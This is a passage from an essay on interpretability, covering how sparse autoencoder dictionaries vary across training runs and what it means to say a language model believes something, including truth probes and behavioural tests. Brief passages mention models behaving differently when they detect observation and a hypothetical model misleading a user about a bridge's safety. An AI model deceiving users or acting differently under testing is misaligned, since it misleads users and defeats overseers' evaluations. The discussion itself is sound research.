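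Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the unstable latents still did less damage to the reconstructed activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatically generated explanations of unstable latents tended to describe spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", whereas a typical stable latent responded to the phrase "no longer".

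The researchers measured how many dimensions the unstable latents' directions effectively filled, giving less weight to dimensions they barely used. Unstable latents filled about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while equally large samples of stable ones filled about 620. A subspace computed from one run's unstable latents also described those of other runs well, and a classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their directions did about as well on another run.

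These results suggest that the runs divide a shared region in different ways. But the region is so large that even a random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would capture, on average, about 59% of the squared length of a random direction. The evidence for a shared region is how much better the subspaces transfer between runs than this baseline, and it doesn't identify a small, meaningful unit that could replace the latents.

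When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automatic explanations could still score highly. Stability therefore seems to depend on something the network acquires in training, which makes the stable latents more convincing.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With about the same number of active latents, standard SAEs had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but they accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. As with stricter criteria for circuits, greater agreement alone doesn't make the remaining dictionaries better descriptions of the network.

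### Trying to make dictionaries agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define agreement between runs more exactly. They call an SAE design nearly identifiable if any two separate trainings on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same *codes* (the lists of latent values for each activation), apart from the order and sign of the entries. Researchers can check this by comparing runs, because the definition doesn't mention true features. If runs disagree, they can't all have recovered one true list of features, but runs that agree might still share a mistake.

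The definition includes codes because a dictionary doesn't always determine them. If a dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and each activation is allowed two entries, then the activation (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4(1, 0) + 1.4(0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) + (0.6, 0.8). Even if every run learned these four entries, the runs could differ in which ones were active. "Feature" could therefore have a definite extension while "this feature is active here" did not. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can also happen in larger dictionaries.

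They also prove that two runs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both rebuild activations almost perfectly, the entries active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular to one another, and the active entries and their values vary enough across inputs. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the rebuilding error does. After the paper was accepted, a check with the proof software Lean showed that one assumption about this variation was too weak, and Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a stronger one.

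They then modified the TopK design in three steps. They allowed negative latent values, added a penalty for overlapping entries, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its code five times. They tested each version on activations from Pythia 160M and on artificial activations built from 4,096 random directions. In the table, "dictionary" is the average cosine between matched entries, ignoring sign. "Active entries" is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

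| Design | Artificial: dictionary | Artificial: active entries | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| with negative values | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| and an overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| and a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The version with all three changes agreed almost perfectly on the artificial activations, but it agreed less than any other version on Pythia and on DINOv2, a vision model. Yet it rebuilt Pythia's activations the most accurately. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training has trouble finding the best solution for real activations, and say their dictionaries may also be too small.

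Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations have no single true dictionary. The researchers made the artificial activations from one, but nobody knows whether Pythia's activations have one too. Nelson and colleagues write that two SAEs with different concepts "surely cannot both be correct", but they say this about a field that assumes there is a true mechanism to find.

### From latents to subspaces

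To apply the supervaluation rule to these results, suppose for now that each trained dictionary gives an admissible reading of "feature", on which the word applies to that dictionary's entries. In a small example, two runs describe the same three-dimensional subspace, and latents can take negative values.

- Run A has the entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- Run B has the entries (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

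All six directions have length 1, and the cosine between an entry of A and an entry of B is always 2/3 or −1/3. By the 0.7 rule, the runs share no features.

1. "(1, 0, 0) is a feature" is true on reading A and false on reading B, so it is indeterminate. The same goes for each of the other five directions.
2. "(1, 0, 0) is a weighted sum of features" is true on both readings. On reading B, it is 2/3 of the first entry plus 2/3 of the second minus 1/3 of the third. The sentence is therefore determinately true.
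3. The same reasoning works for every direction in the subspace. "The features span this subspace" is determinately true, although no particular direction in it is determinately a feature.

In practice, the subspaces from different runs match only approximately, so a claim about them needs a margin of error, such as "these features have at least 90% of their squared length in this subspace". The claim may also be too coarse to be useful. Someone looking for the direction that represents deception gains little from knowing that it lies in a 450-dimensional subspace.

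Many claims about single latents may still be safe. If a latent has a counterpart in all 96 runs, then "some feature lies within 46 degrees of this direction" is true on every reading sampled so far. But a further search could find an exception, as with the circuits for GPT-2. The rule also treats a latent that reappears in 95% of runs the same as one that reappears in 5%.

### Rival readings or failed searches?

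All this assumes that each trained dictionary is an acceptable answer. One could object that most of them are failed attempts to find the right one. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many *local optima* of SAE training. At a local optimum, every small change makes the dictionary worse, but a very different dictionary might be better. If a better one exists, the dictionary at the local optimum violates any axiom like *Economy*, which requires that no alternative do better. If only one dictionary had the lowest possible loss, at most one of the 96 would be admissible.

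Gerasimov and colleagues built an example in which the search does fail. They made artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of these directions lying in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the known directions poorly. The researchers had chosen the 20 directions themselves, so there was a correct answer, but the SAEs found little more than the plane.

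Different dictionaries might also be partial lists of the same set of features rather than competing accounts of it. If a network has far more features than a dictionary has latents, different runs may find different features, and a latent's absence from one run is no evidence against it. The stitching results offer some support for this, because latents with no close counterpart in another dictionary usually improved that dictionary when added to it. That experiment compared dictionaries of different sizes, but if the result also held for dictionaries trained with different seeds, many unmatched latents would be features that the other dictionary had missed.

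However, it isn't clear why the dictionary with the lowest loss should be the right one. In the artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues used extra knowledge about the activations to move the unstable latents closer to the true directions. After they retrained the encoder, the dictionary reconstructed the activations no better than before. So minimizing loss may not lead to the true directions, even where they exist.

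Better searches haven't removed the disagreement either. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. For Pythia, the encoder with the lowest error produced the least agreement. Supporters of a single true list of features can reply that these searches are still not good enough, and they may be right, but they could say the same about almost any result.

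The artificial example also shows that a reproducible subspace can't settle whether only one reading is correct, because the runs there disagreed within a plane even though one list was correct. That list was correct because of how the researchers generated the activations. For a language model, the closest equivalent is probably how the network computes its activations and later uses them. If later neurons respond to particular directions in the shared subspace, dictionaries that mix those directions come from failed searches. If later neurons use the subspace without favouring any directions, several readings remain admissible. Removing unstable latents shows how much they matter, but doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

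For now, we can call "this unstable latent is a feature" indeterminate only if we assume that the dictionaries are equally acceptable. The corresponding claim about the subspace is safer because it doesn't depend on that assumption. It was also true in the artificial example, where one list was correct.

### Is there one true decomposition?

Williams and colleagues question whether there is a right dictionary to find. As examples of the idea that there is, they quote Bereska and Gavves on "the true, disentangled features" and other researchers on "carving neural networks at their joints". They argue that expecting a right dictionary affects how researchers interpret results. In *feature splitting*, for example, a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by narrower ones in a larger dictionary. One dictionary had a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text), and a larger one had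 three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Researchers tend to treat this as a problem, which it is only if one level of detail is correct.

Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the true one. They treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when explaining a brain circuit, and as a complicated process when explaining ion channels. Williams and colleagues recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding something often requires several models suited to different aims. One way of dividing up a network might be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception.

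This fits the results about dictionary size. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify text, the best size depended on the dataset, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. Researchers may also be able to relate dictionaries of different sizes, as biologists relate cells to organs, because meta-latents resemble the latents of smaller dictionaries.

Pluralism explains seed dependence less well, because two runs with the same size, data and training objective serve the same purpose, as do the rival circuits in small networks. Pluralism is also partly a prediction about networks. If one dictionary turned out to be best for control, prediction and every other purpose, it would be reasonable to call it the true one, and researchers who search for ground truth could say they had been right to look.

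Pluralism and supervaluation both allow several decompositions, but they assign truth values differently. Suppose one researcher studying the cube layer wants to predict a later neuron that responds to red, and another wants to tell the four kinds of picture apart with one feature each. The property vectors suit the first aim and the object vectors the second. A pluralist can say that "(1, 0) is a feature" is true relative to the first aim and false relative to the second. A supervaluationist considers both readings at once and counts the sentence as indeterminate for everyone.

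The difference between pluralism and supervaluation matters when researchers find a new purpose for a network. For a pluralist, the new purpose can make more sentences true without changing which sentences were true for the old purposes. If supervaluation also has to cover the decomposition used for the new purpose, sentences that were determinately true may become indeterminate. Pluralism can also hide a real disagreement about which directions the later layers use, as can giving each theory its own notion of truth.

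The two approaches can be combined. A researcher can choose a purpose and a dictionary size that suits it, then ask what is true under every acceptable dictionary of that size. For fine detail, a latent for Einstein may be a better unit than separate latents for scientists and for Germany. Whether the network has a feature for Einstein at that level of detail would still depend on whether dictionaries trained with other seeds also contain one.

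## What "belief" refers to in a language model

To find out what a model believes, researchers look for a state that varies with whether the model takes a claim to be true. A latent for Einstein would not be a belief about him, even if every dictionary contained one. It could be equally active on "Einstein was born in Germany" and "Einstein was born in France", but someone who believes the first sentence rejects the second. Researchers took the word "belief" from everyday use, whereas "feature" and "circuit" got their present uses from people who study networks.

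The older meaning matters because people rely on it. Few people outside the field will draw any conclusion if researchers decide that the circle of weekdays counts as a feature. But if researchers say that a model believes a drug is safe, a doctor may expect the model to recommend the drug, defend it when challenged and change its mind if a trial goes badly. A narrower meaning of "belief" might not justify any of these expectations.

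### An old word or a new one

In his 1972 paper, Lewis treated everyday psychology as the theory that gives "belief" its meaning. He didn't claim that anyone had ever proposed this theory, only that the word works as if someone had. The theory consists of platitudes, which everybody knows and expects others to know. For example:

- People usually believe what they see in front of them.
- Someone who wants to stay dry and believes that it is raining will tend to take an umbrella.
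- Someone who believes that the shop shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday will tend to believe that the shop is shut today.

Beliefs are whatever states have the causes and effects that the platitudes about belief describe, and scientists have to find out which states those are. The states can differ from one kind of thing to another, just as "the capital" names a different city in each country. So a language model could have beliefs even though nothing in it resembles a brain cell.

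The platitudes also mention desires and perceptions, so Lewis's method defines all these words together. A state can be a belief only if other states function as desires, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model wants anything. Lewis's looser rule requires a state to satisfy only most of the platitudes, but then whether a model has beliefs depends on which platitudes are listed. A list with many platitudes about seeing and hearing would exclude more models than a list mainly about reasoning.

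Researchers could instead use "belief" as a new technical term. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that AI systems may require a broader concept of *propositional attitudes*. These are attitudes such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. For example, a thermostat may not believe anything, but in a broad sense it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.

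If "belief" keeps its everyday meaning, a failed search for beliefs could lead researchers to discover that language models have none, but if it is a new term, they could respond to the failure by changing the definition. Chalmers thinks there are several related notions, which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on, and that disputes about which one is really belief are at least partly verbal. Whether a given model meets the conditions for one of these notions is still a factual question.

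### Four criteria

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) takes a middle course, drawing its criteria for a "belief-like" internal state partly from philosophical theories of belief and partly from what would be useful to people who study models. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work well on it. For example, you can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money.

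A candidate for belief is an internal state paired with a *decoder*, such as a probe, that turns the state into a verdict on a claim. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which can serve as an axiom for "believes".

- *Accuracy.* Where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, most of the verdicts are true.
- *Coherence.* The verdicts fit together. A state that counts "Paris is in France" as true should count "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same verdict when someone rewords a claim, and it should handle combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
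- *Uniformity.* The same decoder works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job candidates.
- *Use.* The model uses the state, in a way appropriate for belief, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require *Accuracy* because true beliefs should help to explain why a model does so well. They considered requiring reasonable verdicts instead of true ones, but it is much harder to check what a model should reasonably conclude from most of the internet. However, researchers can test *Accuracy* only on claims whose truth is settled, such as which city is a country's capital, but not on whether most people benefit from multivitamins.

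An imaginary experiment illustrates *Use*. Someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers then push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model switches its recommendation from the umbrella to the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

*Uniformity* is not one of Lewis's platitudes, because people don't assume that a person's beliefs about cities and numbers must take the same form in the brain. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They defend *Uniformity* on practical grounds, arguing that a state that needed a different decoder for every sentence would be of little use to researchers. The criteria also leave out desire, which is essential to the everyday theory. Anyone who adopts these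 four criteria as a definition is therefore using "belief" in a partly new sense.

### What truth probes found

In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones and judged them by accuracy alone. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. This happened even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

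Burns and colleagues had instead trained probes mainly to produce coherent outputs, without labels showing which sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein report that these probes also handled negation poorly.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) later had more success. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they used carefully chosen sets of simple statements and found that models separate true from false along directions in activation space. But the direction for statements about cities changed when the statements contained a negation. One explanation they considered was that models represent the truth of each type of statement without having a single truth feature. One of them added, in a comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, that probes seemed to generalise better in larger models, based on three sizes of Llama 2.

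*Truth is Universal*, by Bürger and colleagues, offers a more specific explanation of the trouble with negation. It concludes that models have two truth directions. The *general* direction separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. The *polarity-sensitive* direction also separates them, but it reverses for negated statements. In the simplified example below, each direction gives a reading of 1 or −1.

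| Sentence | General | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly. | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly. | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions give identical readings on the first two sentences, so training a probe only on such sentences can't distinguish between them, and the probe might learn their sum. The sum correctly classifies every sentence without "not" but doesn't indicate whether a negated sentence is true. A probe that used it would therefore perform at chance on negated sentences. This would fit the fall to around 50%, but it doesn't establish that the early probes worked this way.

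The polarity-sensitive reading labels a sentence true if it would be true without any "not". It satisfies *Accuracy* on a test set with no negations, but it violates *Coherence* because it labels both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" false. Adding *Coherence* to the theory therefore rules out a reading of "belief" that *Accuracy* alone allowed.

Bürger and colleagues used a classifier based on this analysis to distinguish simple true statements from false ones 94% of the time and detect more complex lies 95% of the time. These results are good evidence that models contain a state that tracks more than the wording of simple sentences. Like all probe results, they are weaker evidence for *Use*.

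Marks and Tegmark tested *Use* more directly. They asked a model whether a statement was true, altered its activations along a candidate truth direction, and measured how likely it was to answer "True" or "False". Edits that systematically make the answers worse are evidence that the model relies on the direction. But a model that relies on the direction to answer true-or-false questions might not rely on it when it gives advice or writes code.

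Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have since tested models against all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on single attention heads and on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Large models did well on *Accuracy*. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports *Use*. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, as *Uniformity* requires, but *Coherence* was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging and think that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories.

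This is the most direct support so far for applying the four criteria to language models. But the moderate result for *Coherence* matters because *Coherence* is the criterion that rules out the polarity-sensitive reading. A direction that works across subjects also may not be the only one that does.

### One state, several or none

Probably no state in any current model meets the criteria without exception. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein treat each criterion as a matter of degree. The states that satisfy the criteria best can then count as admissible, as with the ranked readings of a theory that has exceptions.

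Even so, some cases have no clear answer. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Whether the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome depends on how much coherence belief requires, and neither everyday usage nor the four criteria specify this exactly.

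Several states may also meet the criteria equally well. Suppose three attention heads do, and all three represent "Paris is in France" as true. Under the supervaluation rule, "The model believes that Paris is in France" is then true, because it is true whichever head we choose. Only "This head contains the belief" is indeterminate. The choice of head therefore matters for editing the belief, but not for finding out what the model believes.

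A more serious problem arises when two states track different things but agree on every claim in the test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in a set of claims about settled facts, the true claims are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. A probe trained on such a set could learn to detect any of these properties.

*Coherence* would not exclude a state that tracked truth in a consistent novel, because the claims true in the novel cohere with one another. *Accuracy* would exclude the state if the novel made London the capital of France, but not if the novel differed from reality only on claims that nobody tested.

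Majority opinion is not always coherent. Suppose one person thinks that a shop is open and sells milk, a second thinks only that it is open, and a third thinks only that it sells milk. Two of the three think it is open and two think it sells milk, but only one thinks both. A state that tracked majority opinion would represent each claim as true but their combination as false. If such cases are rare, though, the state may still be as coherent as belief requires.

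### True or widely held to be true

Suppose a model contains two states that did equally well on tests of all four criteria. State T tracks what is true, and state W tracks what most people think is true. The researchers tested only claims like the first two in the table.

| Claim | Verdict of T | Verdict of W |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | true | true |
| Penguins can fly. | false | false |
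| Bats are blind. | false | true |
| Goldfish can remember things for months. | true | false |

If each state counts as an admissible reading of "belief", the supervaluation rule makes it true that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, false that it believes penguins can fly, and indeterminate whether it believes bats are blind.

The rule also makes some conditional claims about beliefs true. "If the model is wrong about bats, it is wrong about goldfish too" is true on both readings, because T is right about both and W is wrong about both. Lewis's demand for a single referent is less helpful, because when two states tie, "belief" names nothing, and even the claim that the model believes that Paris is the capital of France is false.

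Researchers are supposed to test *Accuracy* on claims where they expect the model to be right. Adding claims about bats and goldfish to the test would make T the more accurate state, but it would also assume that the model doesn't share the common mistakes about them, which is the point in dispute. If the model does share the mistake about bats, W's error there might be one of the model's false beliefs.

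The remedy also doesn't work for the claims people most want to know about. If nobody knows whether multivitamins help most people, researchers can't use that claim to choose between T and W. The two states may well differ on it, and then "The model believes that multivitamins help most people" is indeterminate. The rule does give a definite answer about Paris, but researchers already expected the model to be right about that.

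*Use* may be more help. Researchers could alter each state and see which one changes the model's answers. But tracking both truth and opinion can help a model predict human writing. Truth is useful for continuing an encyclopedia article about bats, and opinion for continuing a conversation between people who are mistaken about them. Altering either state could therefore change the answers in some setting, so *use* selects T only if we can say which settings call for belief.

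### Belief or acceptance

Two states can also have the same content and still be different attitudes. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises this possibility using the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a traveller who believes traffic will be light may still accept that it will be heavy, and plan for that, if she has a flight to catch. With the same belief, she would accept that it will be light if she were going to the beach.

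Suppose someone tells a model to assume that a flight will be two hours late and to plan an evening around it. A truth probe might classify "The flight will be late" as true and its negation as false. The same probe might work for assumptions about hotels and weather, and changing the state it detects might change the plan. That state could do well on all four criteria even though the model was only accepting what it had been told to assume.

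Friedman and Duede explain that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance: a belief should change with the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while an acceptance may change with what is at stake. Researchers could therefore raise the stakes of a mistake about the flight without giving the model new evidence, or give it new evidence without changing the stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to make this distinction, and that designing suitable data would take further research.

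How the supervaluation rule treats the late flight depends on what "belief" means:

- If the four criteria are the whole definition of a new technical term, the state is a belief in that sense, and "The model believes that the flight will be late" is true.
- Suppose instead that a theory contains both "believes" and "accepts", applies the same four criteria to each and adds only that no state is both. One admissible reading then calls the state a belief and another calls it an acceptance. "The model believes that the flight will be late" is indeterminate, while "The model believes or accepts that the flight will be late" is true.
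- If "belief" keeps its everyday meaning, the difference in how belief and acceptance respond to stakes and evidence is part of that meaning. There may then be a fact about which attitude the model has, and researchers who have tested only the four criteria don't know it.

One could strengthen the theory with a fifth axiom, *Stability*, requiring that a model's judgment of a claim change with evidence but not with stakes. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a related requirement, that beliefs stay fairly stable over time, but leave open whether to adopt it because methods for measuring it are immature.

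*Stability* might also be too strict. Some philosophers think a person's beliefs come in fragments that are available in different situations. For example, someone may be able to dial a phone number on a keypad but not recite it. If they are right, a verdict that varies from one context to another could still be a belief.

### Looking inside or interpreting the whole

*Representationalists* hold that believing something means having an internal state that has the right content and plays the right role in behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world, such as carrying information about it and influencing behaviour. They argue that language models meet all five.

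Much of their evidence comes from a model trained on moves in Othello. Probes identified the contents of a square with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model played equally well after that move, so it wasn't just repeating games it had seen. Chalmers adds that when researchers changed the activations for a black piece on a square to those for a white piece, the model chose moves that suited a white piece.

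This is strong evidence that the model represents the board. Showing that a state is a belief takes more evidence, because a represented claim could also be a goal or a supposition. Chalmers says that probing applies to belief-like states but has no obvious extension to goals. In the Othello model, the state seems belief-like because it matches the actual board and the model uses it to choose legal moves.

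*Interpretationists*, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that best explain its behaviour as a whole. On this view, beliefs and desires are attributed together and don't require any particular internal state, so a truth direction is at most a clue to what a model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein think the main question for interpretationists is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

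The two views can differ on when there is a fact about what a model believes. Suppose a model tells a user that a bridge is safe. It might believe this and want to inform the user, or it might believe that the bridge is dangerous and want to mislead them. More behaviour would usually help to decide between these explanations, such as whether the model sends its own delivery over the bridge. But if both explanations fitted everything the model would ever do equally well, an interpretationist would have no basis for choosing between them and would treat "The model believes that the bridge is safe" as indeterminate.

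A representationalist could use a truth probe to settle the question, but only if researchers had already established that the probe detects belief. To establish this, researchers usually assume that the model believes obvious truths or answers sincerely. The representationalist therefore relies on some interpretation too, though perhaps only at the start.

Lewis's later approach used evidence about both behaviour and internal workings. In 1974, he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant by his words, whereas Davidson had allowed only facts about behaviour. Chalmers proposes a version for AI systems that starts from weights, activations, inputs, outputs, training history and relevant facts about the environment.

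According to Chalmers, theories of mental content mostly rely on the information a state carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract subjects such as democracy. Theories based on use work better for abstract subjects but often leave several interpretations open. This is a reason to combine the two, but even then, different interpretations can fit equally well, as with T and W.

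Chalmers hopes researchers will one day build a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. During a game of chess, it might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win. If some attitudes are indeterminate, a complete log would be misleading because some of its entries would be arbitrary. A more cautious log could mark entries as unsettled unless they are true on every admissible reading.

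Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but don't pursue, the more general possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that no determinate fact settles how concepts like belief apply to them. Supervaluation suggests that this indeterminacy need not affect every claim about what a model believes, since "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" can be true even if "The model believes that bats are blind" is indeterminate.

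### Testing across contexts

Friedman and Duede use the examples of acceptance and of widely held claims to argue that internal methods need behavioural tests across many contexts. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce narrow, local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

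Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. To test whether a model believes bats are blind, they could ask it directly, request advice for a homeowner with bats in the attic, and put an accurate article about bat eyesight earlier in the conversation. A model that held this belief should give advice consistent with it and abandon the belief after reading the article. A model that was only predicting popular opinion might give accurate advice from the start.

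Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could identify stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because language models did little besides produce text. That reason is weaker now. Friedman and Duede point to systems that search the web, write code and send emails, and these actions give researchers more to interpret than answers to questions do.

Researchers can also use behavioural tests to check a model's statements about itself. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, have models choose between two options described by graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model names as most important with the one that best explains its choices. If a model's stated reason for choosing flats was price but its choices followed size, the statement would be poor evidence of what guided those choices.

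Friedman and Duede go further and suggest that researchers can answer many practical questions about language models without deciding whether the models have beliefs. That seems right for predicting how a model will behave in situations much like those already tested. It is less convincing when a model might recognise a test, since models may change their behaviour when they detect observation, as Friedman and Duede mention. A model could then give the same answers in every test whether or not it believed them. Evidence from its activations could help to distinguish these cases, so behavioural tests can't fully replace examining a model's internals.

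The two methods work better together. Researchers could read T and W in each of the conversations about bats, then alter each state to see what changes. If T controlled the model's advice and its direct answers, while W affected its output only when it had to predict what other people would say, researchers would have good reason to call T the belief. If both states controlled the output in every kind of conversation, both readings would remain admissible, so "The model believes that bats are blind" would still be indeterminate.
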